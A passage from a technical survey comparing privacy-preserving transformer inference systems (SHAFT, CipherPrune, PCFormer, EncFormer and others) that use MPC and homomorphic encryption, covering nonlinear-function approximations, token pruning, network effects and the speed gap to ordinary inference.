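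SHAFT uses close approximations of both GeLU and Softmax and needs no retraining. Its GeLU has a maximum error of 0.0046, about half of BOLT's, and needs one fewer communication round and two fewer multiplications. Kei and Chow report accuracy comparable to that of ordinary inference on three GLUE tasks. On local networks, SHAFT ran 4.6 to 5.3 times as fast as BumbleBee, which also approximates the functions closely. It was about as fast as SIGMA and exchanged 25 to 41 per cent less data.

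The choice of protocol can even reverse the speed ranking of accurate and crude systems. In *SecFormer*'s tests, PUMA took 3.7 times as long as MPCFormer. *CipherPrune* (Zhang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) compared its own system with both on BERT-large and GPT2-large. That system was 6.6 to 9.4 times as fast as MPCFormer but only 2.8 to 4.6 times as fast as PUMA, which implies that PUMA was roughly twice as fast as MPCFormer. This is probably because PUMA was designed for a more efficient three-party protocol and loses that advantage on CrypTen.

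*EncFormer* (2026) reduces the time spent on the nonlinear functions in another way, by computing matrix products under CKKS and switching to MPC for GeLU, Softmax and LayerNorm. In one version tested on a fast network, those three functions took 7 of 180 seconds, and eliminating the time spent on GeLU would have made the system only 2 per cent faster. That version used a slow CKKS library, and with a faster one the three functions would take up a larger share of the total time.

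EncFormer is only partial evidence for using accurate approximations, because it approximates GeLU closely but simplifies Softmax and LayerNorm and needs distillation. It scored 0.7 to 2.5 points below an ordinary BERT on three GLUE tasks.

### Accurate functions only where they matter

A compromise is to use accurate functions for some tokens and faster ones for the rest. This suits MPC better than CKKS, because CKKS applies the same polynomial to every number in a ciphertext.

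CipherPrune chooses by token. In each layer, it scores every token by the average attention it receives, which the parties can compute from their shares without exchanging messages. They then compare the score with two thresholds that the model learned during fine-tuning:

- Tokens below the lower threshold drop out of all later calculations.
- Tokens between the thresholds get cheaper functions. GeLU becomes 0.5x + 0.28367x² between −1.7626 and 1.7626, with 0 and x outside that range, and the exponential uses three squarings instead of six.
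- Tokens above the upper threshold get the accurate functions.

Dropping tokens openly would reveal which words mattered. The parties therefore swap tokens under MPC until the unimportant ones are at the end, then remove them. They learn how many tokens remain but not which ones.

The table gives times for BERT-base with 128 tokens on a fast network, and average scores on MNLI, QNLI, SST-2 and MRPC.

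| System | Time | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| BOLT with all tokens | 484.5 s | 89.3 |
| BOLT with half the tokens removed | 245.4 s | 89.3 |
| CipherPrune, removing tokens only | 115.3 s | 89.5 |
| CipherPrune, also using cheaper functions | 79.1 s | 89.4 |

The faster functions saved 31 per cent of the remaining time and lowered accuracy by about 0.1 points, a far better trade-off than Quad's. But most of the total saving came from removing tokens, and many of those were padding. The QNLI texts that Zhang and colleagues sampled averaged 48.5 tokens, and the system padded them to 128, so more than 60 per cent of the positions held no text. A user willing to reveal the length could skip the padding and get part of the speedup without any pruning. CipherPrune already reveals roughly the same information, since the number of tokens left after the first layer depends mainly on the padding.

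By the last layer, GeLU traffic is about what a single token would need. This works for a classifier, but a language model would need to keep more of the text. Zhang and colleagues found that using simpler functions on more tokens hurt accuracy less than removing more tokens, because a token still carries some information when its GeLU is only roughly approximated.

*PCFormer* (Zeng, Pang and colleagues, AAAI 2026) applies Softmax only to selected tokens in attention and GeLU only to selected channels in the feed-forward block. The remaining tokens and channels go through a trained linear map instead. Where the nonlinear function is skipped, the matrix products before and after it can merge into one, which runs in parallel with the slower nonlinear work.

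PCFormer fixes the selection during fine-tuning, so it spends no time on pruning at inference. BERT-base took 62.2 seconds with PCFormer, compared with 104.9 for CipherPrune and 260.5 for BOLT on the same machine, and averaged 89.5 on the same four tasks. On BERT-large, PCFormer was 1.9 times as fast as CipherPrune. Unlike CipherPrune's selection, a fixed one cannot adapt to each text, which could matter if users' texts differ from the training data. Zeng and colleagues also found that accuracy was more sensitive to the number of tokens that skipped Softmax than to the number of channels that skipped GeLU.

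### How the network changes the ranking

A slow network can change these comparisons because the systems exchange very different amounts of data. For one input in *SecFormer*'s tests, PUMA exchanges 100 gigabytes, SecFormer 23.6 and MPCFormer 6.5. If the traffic splits evenly between the two directions, sending it over a link of 100 megabits per second would take about 67, 16 and 4 minutes respectively. SecFormer and MPCFormer nearly tie on a fast network, but on this link SecFormer would take almost four times as long. An accurate GeLU would then add over 11 minutes instead of 8 seconds.

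Delay has a different effect because it adds waiting time to every communication round. With a round trip of 80 milliseconds, the 24 LayerNorms in BERT-base would add 104 seconds of waiting in MPCFormer, which uses CrypTen's 54-round method, and 42 seconds in SecFormer, which needs 22 rounds. SecFormer's GeLU needs about eight more rounds per layer than MPCFormer's Quad, but this adds only 8 seconds over 12 layers. SecFormer would therefore be faster on a link with plenty of bandwidth but a long delay.

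*EncFormer* gives the following times, in minutes, for BERT-base with 128 tokens on four networks. BLB is another system that combines CKKS with MPC.

| System | 1,000 Mbit/s, 0.3 ms | 400 Mbit/s, 4 ms | 100 Mbit/s, 4 ms | 100 Mbit/s, 80 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOLT | 15.5 | 18.5 | 77.9 | 122.7 |
| BumbleBee | 4.3 | 6.2 | 11.6 | 21.3 |
| BLB | 2.5 | 3.8 | 6.6 | 13.2 |
| EncFormer | 2.1 | 2.9 | 4.6 | 8.9 |

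The systems rank in the same order on every network, but the gaps between them change. EncFormer is about 7 times as fast as BOLT on the fastest network and 14 times as fast on the slowest. The last two columns differ only in network delay, and EncFormer's extra 4.3 minutes correspond to about 3,400 round trips. The other systems' figures come from their own papers, so small differences mean little. For example, BOLT took 8.1 minutes on a fast network in Zhang and colleagues' tests, about half the time listed here.

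Systems that use only homomorphic encryption do not slow down on slower networks, since they need only one message each way. *EncFormer* compares its own method with two such systems, Powerformer and THOR, using the same CKKS library for all three. EncFormer's GeLU takes 3.4 seconds on the fastest network and 30 seconds on the slowest, while Powerformer's takes 8.3 seconds and THOR's 29.4 on any network. EncFormer still has the shortest total time, at 180 to 218 seconds compared with 344 for Powerformer and 623 for THOR, because Powerformer and THOR spend 104 and 338 seconds on bootstrapping. The paper describes these as times per layer, but THOR's total is close to the 602 seconds that its designers report for the whole model.

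### The gap to ordinary inference

Large language models remain very slow under encryption. For Llama-2-7B on eight RTX 4090 graphics cards, Park and colleagues report 85 seconds to process the prompt and 33 seconds for each token of the answer. At that rate, a 100-token answer would take nearly an hour. They estimated these times by measuring one of the model's 32 layers and multiplying by 32. They also encrypted only the last 128 tokens of the prompt and left out the step that picks the next token from the model's probabilities.

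Going from four GPUs to eight made processing the prompt 1.7 times as fast, but generating the answer only 1.15 times as fast. Newer GPUs may help more. Park and colleagues cite an earlier system that processed 128 encrypted tokens with Llama-3-8B in 295 seconds on eight H100s and in 134 seconds on eight newer B200s.

CKKS inference is about four orders of magnitude slower than ordinary inference, which Al Badawi and colleagues consider too slow for many applications in which a person waits for the answer. Systems that combine CKKS with MPC are similarly slow. EncFormer's best time is 2.1 minutes, about 28,000 times the roughly 4.5 milliseconds that ordinary BERT-base takes on one A100 card.

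Better substitutes for the three functions can close only a small part of this gap. In *SecFormer*'s tests, everything except GeLU, Softmax and LayerNorm took 8.5 seconds. Even if those functions took no time, SecFormer would be only 2.3 times as fast as it is now.
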